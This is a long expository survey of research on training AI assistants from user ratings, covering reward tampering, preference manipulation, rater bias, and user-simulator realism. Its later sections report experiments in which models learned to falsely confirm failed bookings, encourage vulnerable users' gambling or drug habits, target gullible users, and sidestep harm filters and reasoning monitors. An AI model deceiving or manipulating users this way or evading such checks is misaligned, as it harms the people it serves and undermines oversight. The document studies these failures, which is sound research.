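Users must therefore notice about 71% of false claims before admitting failure wins more approval than lying. The assistant's success rate doesn't affect this threshold, because a more capable assistant has fewer failures to lie about but gains just as much from each lie. The threshold depends heavily on how users react to admitted failures. If they approved 60% of them instead of 30%, it would fall to about 35%.

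To penalise the lie, a checker has to compare the assistant's report with the outcome. The honest assistant's reports are then right every time, and the liar's 70% of the time. A checker that measures only whether the task succeeded scores both assistants at 70%, so adding its score to the approval score leaves the liar's 13-point advantage among inattentive users unchanged.

An assistant that can tell its users apart can earn even more approval by lying only to those who rarely notice. Suppose half of them notice 20% of false claims and half notice 95%. Lying only to the inattentive half earns about 78% approval, compared with 75% for lying to everyone and 72% for honesty. The attentive users' complaints then train the model to stop lying to them, but it keeps lying to the others.

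### When the model changes the rater

The users in that example have fixed standards, but an assistant in daily use may also change what people want. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses agents that learn while in use and can influence the process that rewards them. An assistant might change the feedback by persuading users to value confident answers, or change the information users base their feedback on by hiding a failed test.

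The running example is a small grid on which an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can correct this by visiting the user, but it can also step on tiles that change the rewards directly. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent earns the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and then collecting them all.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain makes an incentive possible but not certain. In live training, a chain runs from the assistant's answers through the user's opinions to later ratings, so this method can't rule out an incentive to influence those opinions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model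 learns to exploit it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models users whose preferences change over time. In its example, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Showing them scores −100 the first time, by his original standards, and +100 each time after that, by his new ones. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him is the best policy over any period longer than two steps. Yet the original Bob would reject this policy, even for a future in which he had become a conspiracy theorist.

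Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the system's actions have predictable effects and a change of preferences is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, its best policy is to cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Training only on immediate reactions creates its own problems. Clickbait gets attention immediately but reduces trust later, so training discourages it only if the reward accounts for that loss. Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025, can also be rewarded within a single reply.

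Changing the training method, but not the reward, can also make a short-sighted learner pursue later gains. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the data it later receives. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them reduces accuracy now but makes the other easier to predict later. Ordinary training did not produce this behaviour, but population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, often did.

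The difference comes from the selection between learners. Each learner updates only on its current error, but selection favours learners whose earlier predictions made the present task easier. A company adds a similar step when it tries several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the best figures after a few weeks. It could select a version that has changed its users, even though every update was based only on immediate reactions.

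### Who gives the ratings

Krueger and colleagues also discuss changes in who uses a system. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. Its recommender then appears to work better for the readers who remain. For example, if 60 of 100 users approve of an assistant and 20 of the other 40 leave, approval rises from 60% to 75% even though no one is happier.

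Even if nobody leaves, the people who give ratings are rarely a random sample of users. If a is a user's chance of approving and r their chance of giving a rating, the average approval among ratings differs from the average among all users by

Cov(r, a) / (average of r)

The covariance, Cov(r, a), is positive if people who rate more often also approve more often, and negative if they approve less often. The error disappears only when r and a are uncorrelated.

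This can reverse a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose that 20% of users are experts, who rate 5% of their conversations, and 80% are novices, who rate 1% of theirs. Experts then supply about 56% of the ratings. Version A pleases 80% of experts and 50% of novices, while version B pleases 60% of experts and 70% of novices. Overall, B pleases 68% of users and A pleases 56%. But about 67% of A's ratings would be positive, compared with 64% of B's, so training on the ratings would favour A.

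The usual correction weights each rating by 1/r, so a novice's rating counts five times as much as an expert's. This works only if the developer knows how often each group rates, every group rates sometimes, and the members of each group who rate resemble those who don't. The last condition is hard to check because the developer has no ratings from people who never rate.

A representative sample can also be less accurate. If experts notice 95% of false claims and novices notice 20%, the average detection rate might be 62% in the unweighted ratings but only 35% across all users. Weighting the ratings to match all users would then reward lying more, because it would give more influence to the people the assistant can fool. A developer should weight ratings to learn what people like, but use expert checks to learn whether the work succeeded.

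### When repeated retraining settles

Performative prediction is a general theory of models that change the data on which developers later retrain them. *Performative Prediction* (2020) considers a developer who repeatedly releases a model, collects the resulting data and fits a new model to it. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data it produces.

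*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states when retraining reaches such a point. The condition is

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data changes when the model changes. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ and so has a single lowest point. It must also be smooth, with β limiting how fast its slope changes as the data or the weights change. If all these conditions hold, there is exactly one stable point and retraining converges to it, but neither is guaranteed if any condition fails.

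Suppose users prefer explanations of 60 words plus 0.4 times the length they are used to, and each new version of the assistant matches their average preference. Starting from 200 words, the length goes to 140, 116 and about 106, and settles at 100. If the factor is 1.1 instead of 0.4, the length goes to 280, 368 and about 465, and keeps growing. With squared error as the loss, γ/β equals 1, so the theorem's boundary is a factor of 1, which is exactly where the length changes from settling to growing indefinitely.

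*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that when ε is at least γ/β, gradual updates can also fail to settle, whatever the step size.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that there may be no stable point when a system acts on a prediction only above some threshold. For example, an assistant might add an explanation whenever it predicts more than a 50% chance that the user will be confused. Suppose 70% of users are confused without the explanation and 30% are confused with it. A model trained on users who didn't get the explanation predicts 70% and adds it. The next model, trained on users who did, predicts 30% and drops it, and the cycle repeats. Cursor's 25% rule for showing an edit also uses a threshold, though that alone doesn't mean it will cycle.

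The original theorem doesn't cover language models, because it requires the loss to be convex in the model's weights, and a neural network's loss is not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) removes that requirement but needs a stronger assumption about how the data changes with the model. To check whether the assumption holds for an assistant's users, a developer would have to run experiments with different versions of the assistant.

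Even if retraining settles on a stable model, that model may be bad. It is the best one for the data it has created, but another model might do better on the data it would create. The measure of performance can also be wrong. If a recommender has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist and now gives him what he wants, retraining on his reactions won't change the recommender.

### Remedies and what they assume

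Asking for ratings later is the simplest remedy for hidden failures. In the false-claim example, users might notice 20% of false claims on the same day and 95% after a month of relying on the work. Moving the rating to the end of the month would cut the lying assistant's approval from about 85% to 66%, below the honest assistant's 72%. Hindsight feedback similarly shows raters the consequences before they judge. This works only if the consequences appear in time and the users who were let down are still there to report them. It also assumes that the assistant hasn't changed users' standards by then. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging everything by a person's final preferences gives a system an incentive to change those preferences, since the earlier ones no longer count.

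Everitt and colleagues consider the opposite approach, in which the agent judges all its plans by its current reward function. An agent that foresees a change to this function may try to prevent it. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if the function will never change has no reason to avoid or seek correction, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

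This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That is plausible when the reward function is a program on a server, but much less so when the reward is a user's opinion, because people's opinions affect what they do next. Carroll and colleagues add that a reward based on someone's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the policy that maximises this reward keeps him one.

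Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made earlier. The method assumes the copies don't affect one another. It worked in their simple tests but not in their simulation of news recommendation, which resembles a real product more closely.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a reward that excludes any gain from influencing the user. The developer first names the "delicate" part of the situation, such as the user's political beliefs or trust in the assistant. A part is delicate when it is hard to say what would be good for it and an agent could easily misuse it. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

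For example, suppose that a plain answer earns an average rating of 0.60. A flattering answer is slightly less useful, which lowers the rating to 0.55, but it also increases the user's trust, which adds 0.15. Ordinary training therefore favours flattery by 0.70 to 0.60. A path-specific objective holds trust at the level it would have reached after the plain answer, so it favours the plain answer by 0.60 to 0.55. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part, which here is the user's trust.

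The agent may still affect it by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays closed when handled at random. People's beliefs may or may not be that robust. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original wish makes him a poet and so changes what he wants, although it gains nothing from the change itself. Carroll and colleagues also object that such objectives don't reward good influence, which is much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist.

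Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One objective they propose accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have, and in Bob's case the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

Path-specific objectives also require an estimate of how the user's trust or beliefs would have developed after a different answer, which nobody observes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. For longer conversations, the developer has to add assumptions about how users change and calculate the effects from a causal model. The developer therefore needs a model of the user to work out which part of users' approval to leave out, even though live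 training was supposed to make such a model unnecessary.

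## Experiments that compare simulated users with real people

How much a simulation can mislead depends on how often its simulated users behave differently from real ones, which researchers can measure. The most direct method is to replace the simulator with people and leave everything else unchanged. Another is to train assistants against different simulators and ask people which assistant they prefer. Researchers have found with both methods that the usual simulators are poor substitutes for people, and with the second that recordings of real users can make a simulator more useful.

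### People in the simulator's place

τ-bench, the predecessor of the test that Kongsilp used, measures how well an agent handles customer service for an airline and a retailer. A language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent makes changes in a database, and the automatic reward is 1 if the database ends in the expected state and 0 if it doesn't. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the customer's part to 451 paid participants in the United States.

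The participants and the simulators talked to the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. After each conversation, the participant answered a survey about whether the task had succeeded and how the conversation had felt. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. Of these, 27 were general-purpose models, and the other four were fine-tuned (trained further on specialised data) to simulate users or write like people.

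The User-Sim Index condenses the comparison into a score from 0 to 100:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

The four D terms cover communication style, how users give information, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react to problems. Each is an average over several simple measurements, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a measurement is m for the simulator and h for people, its score is

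100 × 2 min(m, h) / (m + h)

The score is 100 when the two values match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For example, 49.0% of the messages from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, contained a polite word, compared with 15.3% of the participants' messages, which gives a score of about 48. For messages that had three words or fewer, the shares were 1.0% and 29.0%, which gives a score of about 7.

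The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculated this difference at each level, and averaged the results, weighting each level by its number of tasks. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the survey ratings that the model and the participants gave the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

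The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a more realistic target than 100 because people differ. Stronger models were not generally better at playing customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and its much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, though OpenAI's models tended to improve.

Averaging six such different measures can hide large gaps between them. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 on reactions to problems but 45.1 on communication style. The language measurements are also rough, because they rely on word lists and text patterns. For example, the score for reactions to problems counts words that express annoyance anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

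### Customers who are too easy to serve

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, gave further details only when asked, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full sentences, specified a refund method without being asked, thanked the agent, and finished in three turns.

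Simulators were also slower to object. People complained or repeated that something was wrong, whereas simulators tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o suggested one in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for the participants. In an airline task where the conversation reached the wrong booking, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different route.

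Simulated customers like these make the agent look better than it is. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with the human participants. Its completion rate was higher with most of the simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect about 22 failures per 100 tasks, when the agent would fail about 36 with real people.

The four fine-tuned simulators were exceptions, as the agent did worse with them than with people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, cites one of them, UserLM, as evidence that realistic users expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators do not. But Zhou and colleagues attribute their own results to these models' inability to follow the complicated instructions. UserLM, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A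 simulator that makes an agent fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

The participants were playing a role, so they lost nothing if the agent booked the wrong flight. Real customers may be less patient and more likely to give up, in which case the true gap is wider than the one Zhou and colleagues measured. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulators with real purchase outcomes, points out that τ-bench's simulated customer stops only when its goal is met. However, real customers know their own affairs better than someone reading an instruction sheet, so some of the participants' short and hesitant answers may have come from playing a role. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations that an LLM judge accepted as serious attempts, which removes careless work but may also remove some realistic bad customers.

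### When the database and the customer disagree

The same study compared τ-bench's automatic reward with the participants' own judgment of success. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and about 67% of those with a reward of 1. The reward therefore had almost no relation to whether the customer thought the job was done. Participants' ratings of the agent's efficiency and overall performance were also nearly the same for both rewards.

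Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic reward misses much of what users care about. It gives the same mark for completing a booking as for correctly refusing a request that the airline's rules forbid. It also accepts only the expected final state, even if another solution would have satisfied the customer. Later audits found errors in some of the tasks and rewards.

The participants could have been wrong too. They judged from a chat window that showed the conversation and some of the agent's tool use, so they may have approved of failed work, as Kongsilp's simulated customers did. The study doesn't show whether the customer or the automatic reward was wrong when they disagreed. If the reward were right every time, about 26% of all conversations would be failures that the customer considered successes. Experts would have to review those conversations one by one to find the true share.

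The simulated ratings had different errors. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did, on a scale from 1 to 3. Its ratings were also higher for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower for task success. A developer who trained on these ratings would get a reward that overstates the quality of the experience, and would still have no independent check on the result.

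### What simulators miss in coding and writing

Many requests to an assistant don't come with a goal and a set of rules, as customer service tasks do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. The real users had come with their own requests, so they were not role-playing.

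For each conversation, a language model described how the user behaved, including how they made requests, responded to answers, gave background and expressed themselves. Mehri and colleagues converted the descriptions to numbers and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. This gives a distribution P for real users and Q for simulated ones, where P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

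JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log [P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log [Q(c)/M(c)]

where M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows both when simulators leave out common behaviour and when they invent behaviour that real users rarely show.

Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. The closest simulator in coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The closest in writing was UserLM, at 0.411, but it had been trained on WildChat, including some of the test conversations. Mehri and colleagues found that in coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced requests for alternatives and corrections of errors fairly well. However, it missed the terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders of real programmers, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

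Some of this gap may come from the difference in assistants rather than from the simulators. The real users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and real people might also have behaved differently with the Qwen model. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't account for this, because both sets had used ChatGPT.

The quality of a simulator also depended heavily on the task. HumanLM-opinion, another fine-tuned model, came last among the 31 simulators in customer service, with an index of 46.9, but nearly matched the best in coding, at 0.247. A model can learn how people talk to a chatbot and still fail to follow a page of instructions about a lost order.

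### Training against a simulator and testing on people

Differences in behaviour between simulated users and real people matter for training only if they make the resulting assistant worse. Suh and colleagues tested for this effect by training copies of one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and changing only the simulated user.

A language model first summarised what each WildChat user wanted. The simulated user was given this summary but the assistant was not, so the assistant had to infer the goal from the conversation, as it would with a person. After at most five exchanges, two LLM judges that were also given the goal scored the assistant's help from 0 to 10, and the average score was the reward. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

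All the simulators in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model. For the basic version, Suh and colleagues prompted the model to play a human user, as in most earlier work. For the fine-tuned version, they trained it to predict the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. The judges and their instructions were the same for both, so the real conversations affected how the simulated user talked and what it asked for, while the reward still came from language models.

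Each of 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, choosing the subject from a list. They saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better reply and continued the conversation from it for at least five turns.

The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so participants showed no detectable preference for it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-player (53.4% to 61.1%). Participants often found its responses more personal and natural, though some found them too long or too literary.

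This contrast mixes two differences, the type of simulator and the source of the opening message. The role-player invented its opening message, while conversations with the fine-tuned simulator began with a real user's message. Suh and colleagues also trained assistants with role-players that started from real messages, but they tested those assistants only automatically. One test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, where three other LLM judges checked each answer against a list of requirements. The other test paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with.

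| User simulator in training | Wins over the untrained assistant on WildBench | Score with the basic role-player | Score with a new fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with real openings and varied personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real conversations | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

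Real opening messages helped, but they explain only part of the advantage. Even when the role-player also had real openings, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained with the role-player. Personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist, added little, and the assistant trained with them won 51.0% of its direct comparisons, which is within the margin of error. WildBench also slightly favours the fine-tuned simulator, because the benchmark's tasks come from the same source as the simulator's training data, although the conversations are different.

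A larger role-player did not help either. With a newer model playing the user, the trained assistant beat the untrained one 60.0% of the time when the role-player had 14 billion parameters and 63.3% when it had 32 billion, and the difference was not significant. Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants, with win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of the variety in its data.

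The last two columns of the table show that testing an assistant with the simulator that trained it is misleading. All the trained assistants score about equally well with the basic role-player, but they are up to ten points apart with a new simulator, which Suh and colleagues fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations. In a related test, the advantage of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator grew as conversations got longer, as one would expect if the simulated user's errors build up from turn to turn.

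Suh and colleagues propose such cross-simulator tests as a cheap substitute for studies with people. The tests ranked the assistants in the right order but exaggerated the gains. The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained about 12 points with the new simulator, while real people noticed no improvement. One possible reason is that the same judges supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the assistant may have learned to write responses that those judges score highly.

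The advantage also depended on the kind of task. On WildBench, training with the fine-tuned simulator instead of the basic role-player raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Mathematics and coding tasks usually have a correct answer, and practising with a more realistic simulated user doesn't improve a small model's ability to calculate. For a coding assistant, the result suggests that realistic users matter more for finding out what the programmer wants than for writing working code. Suh and colleagues did not test this on long programming tasks, and their study with people covered only writing.

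### Attempts to narrow the gap

The easiest remedy is a better prompt, but it works badly. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people, and its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) found much the same in conversational search, where simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. With every prompt it tried, a classifier could still easily tell the simulated messages from real ones. But the same simulator's judgments of which search results were relevant already agreed with the official ones, so a model that doesn't write like a user may still be good enough for some jobs.

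Mixing simulators is another inexpensive option. Mehri and colleagues picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 this way reduced the gap with real users in coding from 0.246 to 0.226, but mixing similar simulators did not reduce it. Even the best mixture in coding was about eight times as far from real users as real users were from each other.

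Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, describe CUE, a system that compresses a recorded conversation into a list of numbers representing the user's manner, then turns it into written instructions that any language model can follow. They tested whether an agent would succeed as often with the simulated user as with the real person, using 483 of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. With one Google model playing the user, CUE reduced the error in the agent's success rate from 21 percentage points to 12. The error stayed at about 9 or 10 points with an OpenAI model and rose from 21 to more than 30 with a small Llama model.

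Kantharuban and Mueller found that other persona methods also made simulators sound more human but moved the agent's success rate further from its rate with real people. A more convincing persona can change how difficult or cooperative the simulated customer is, so they recommend checking outcomes directly rather than assuming that realistic conversation produces realistic results.

Developers can also train a simulator by reinforcement learning, but the simulator may then learn to exploit its reward. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains a simulator this way for customer service calls and, for some measures, evaluates it with the same scoring rules used as the reward. People checked samples of the scores and largely agreed with them, which makes the scores more credible. But a simulator can score well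 and still differ from real callers in ways the rules don't cover.

A more basic defence is that a simulator may not need to match people exactly. If it scores every agent 14 points too high, the best agent still comes first. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work in which a change had similar effects on participants and on their simulated twins, which supports using simulators to measure differences. The defence fails if the error varies between agents, for example because only some ask for missing information. Kantharuban and Mueller did not test whether their method preserves the ranking of several agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

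### Real data without a live reward

The experiment by Suh and colleagues is good evidence against training only with role-playing models, at least for small assistants and writing tasks. It is much weaker evidence for live training, because the best assistant in the experiment never learned from a real person's reaction to its own answers. Recorded conversations made the simulated users more realistic, but the training stayed closed. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of real data while keeping the control of closed training.

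This approach depends on the recordings staying relevant. The fine-tuned simulator learned from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As training changes the assistant, it gives answers unlike any those people saw, and the simulator has to extrapolate how a user would respond. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones, which leaves fewer turns to simulate. They also suggest periodically releasing the assistant, collecting new conversations and retraining the simulator on them. The second idea needs some contact with real users, but if a user thanked the assistant for failed work, that would affect only how the simulated user talks, as long as the reward comes from elsewhere.

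None of these studies updated an assistant on live reactions, so they can't show whether that would have worked better than training with the fine-tuned simulator. To find out, researchers would have to train three copies of the same assistant, one with a fine-tuned simulator, one directly on the recorded conversations and one on live reactions, then test all three with new users and an independent check of the results.

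## Experiments that reward a model for simulated approval

It would be unethical to train a chatbot on the approval of people with addictions just to see whether it starts encouraging their addictions. Researchers have therefore mostly used simulated users to study approval as a reward. Because they decide how these users react, the experiments can show what a model learns when some users approve of bad answers, but not how many real users would approve of them.

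### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "feedback gaming". Its experiments imitated a company that keeps retraining its assistant on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training.

In each round, the current model talked to users simulated by a language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues used this indirect method because language models were bad at following instructions to rate only occasionally. They then updated the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely.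 KTO suits user feedback because it needs only one label per answer, whereas many other methods need a choice between two answers to the same question. The process repeated with the updated model and new users until the ratings stopped rising. The data was on-policy throughout, meaning it came from the current model, so the process differed from live training only in that the users were simulated.

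The experiment covered four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | The user's situation | Why a bad answer can win approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit or urge, such as gambling or drug use | The user wants to hear that it is fine | To encourage the user |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool always fails | The user can't see the failure | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
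| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user enjoys it at first and rates later replies more highly | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the worst therapy subjects, the share of harmful answers to vulnerable users reached 100%. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to avoid notice.

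KTO has no special way of searching for such answers, so it depends on the model occasionally producing a slightly more encouraging reply by chance and on users rating that reply more highly. That was enough to overcome the safety training. The same thing happened with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, although Williams and colleagues tuned the training less carefully for them.

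The harmful behaviour emerged in training conversations of only one or two turns, so it did not require long-term planning. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the theoretical worry that a model might slowly change what its users want, but it shows that immediate approval can be enough to produce serious harm.

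### Targeting a small minority

At first, every simulated user would reward a harmful answer. This is reasonable for the booking setting, where errors are hidden from users, but many people who ask a therapist for help want to hear difficult truths. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who would reward harmful encouragement, and others who would not. The model saw notes about each user, as a chatbot with a memory would, that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

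When manipulation could win approval from only 2% of users, the model still learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the share was even smaller.

A small group can probably have this much influence partly because the model trains only on the extremes. If the developer pools all conversations and picks the best-rated sixteenth, 2% of users could supply up to 32% of the positive examples. Real ratings may be similarly concentrated, because most users never rate anything.

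The model could learn to tell gameable users from others even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, the only stated difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour. In another, both groups sent the same opening message, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

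However, these variations used an equal mix of the two groups, which makes targeting easier. Suppose that encouragement earns a rating of 9 from a gameable user and 3 from anyone else, while sound advice earns 5 and 7. If p is the chance that the user is gameable, encouragement has the higher expected rating when

9p + 3(1 − p) > 5p + 7(1 − p)

which means when p is above 50%. In an equal mix, even a weak clue can push p past that point. If only 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The notes in the 2% experiment probably were that informative. It remains unclear whether ordinary conversations would be, although someone who talks to a chatbot every day reveals a lot.

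Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting than users are, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can exploit weaknesses that raters share, but not those of one particular rater. Users tell an assistant about their worries, habits and opinions, and some of them then rate it, so the model has information about the person giving the rating.

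### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One tests whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one. The other tests whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution become more positive when the user claims to like the work. A third test measures how often a model completes sentences with toxic language.

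Many of the trained models scored about the same as the original, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of the therapy users had been gameable, the difference disappeared. A quiz question contains nothing to suggest a gullible user with a gambling problem, so it gives the model no cue to behave as it would with one.

The harmful behaviour extended beyond the situations in training. For example, the model that had learned to give bad advice about risky actions also lied consistently about bookings. The tests didn't cover situations in which such behaviour would appear. A developer can look for it by checking the model's answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, but an outside evaluator usually doesn't have those conversations.

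A general test of manipulation may not solve this. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured manipulation by frontier models in several tasks and found that the ranking of models did not carry over from one task to another. The rates also varied widely with the wording of the instructions, and the most extreme rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly allowed manipulation. A model's good score in a sales test is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave as a therapy chatbot.

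The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning sign either. When Williams and colleagues had a therapy model reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It sometimes showed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own benefit, but openly harmful motives were rare, so a monitor that looks for malicious intentions would miss most of these cases. However, the instructions pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, and such explanations may not reflect what determines its answers.

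### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to curb the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce it but improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety examples were working.

They also tried filtering the data. Before each update, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and rejected those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. One version of this filter had a general instruction, another had a list of principles, and a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. A fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

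In the booking setting, the filter had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This still let it avoid admitting the failure, and it is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which the customer will discover when they try to travel. A remark about the weather can also be honest, so the filter would have to determine why the model made it.

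In therapy talk and politics, the filter failed in a different way. It removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned the behaviour anyway. The conversations that remained were borderline, and users still rated the more encouraging ones higher. The model seems to have extrapolated from these ratings to answers far worse than any that had passed the filter. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if the reward still favours answers closer to them.

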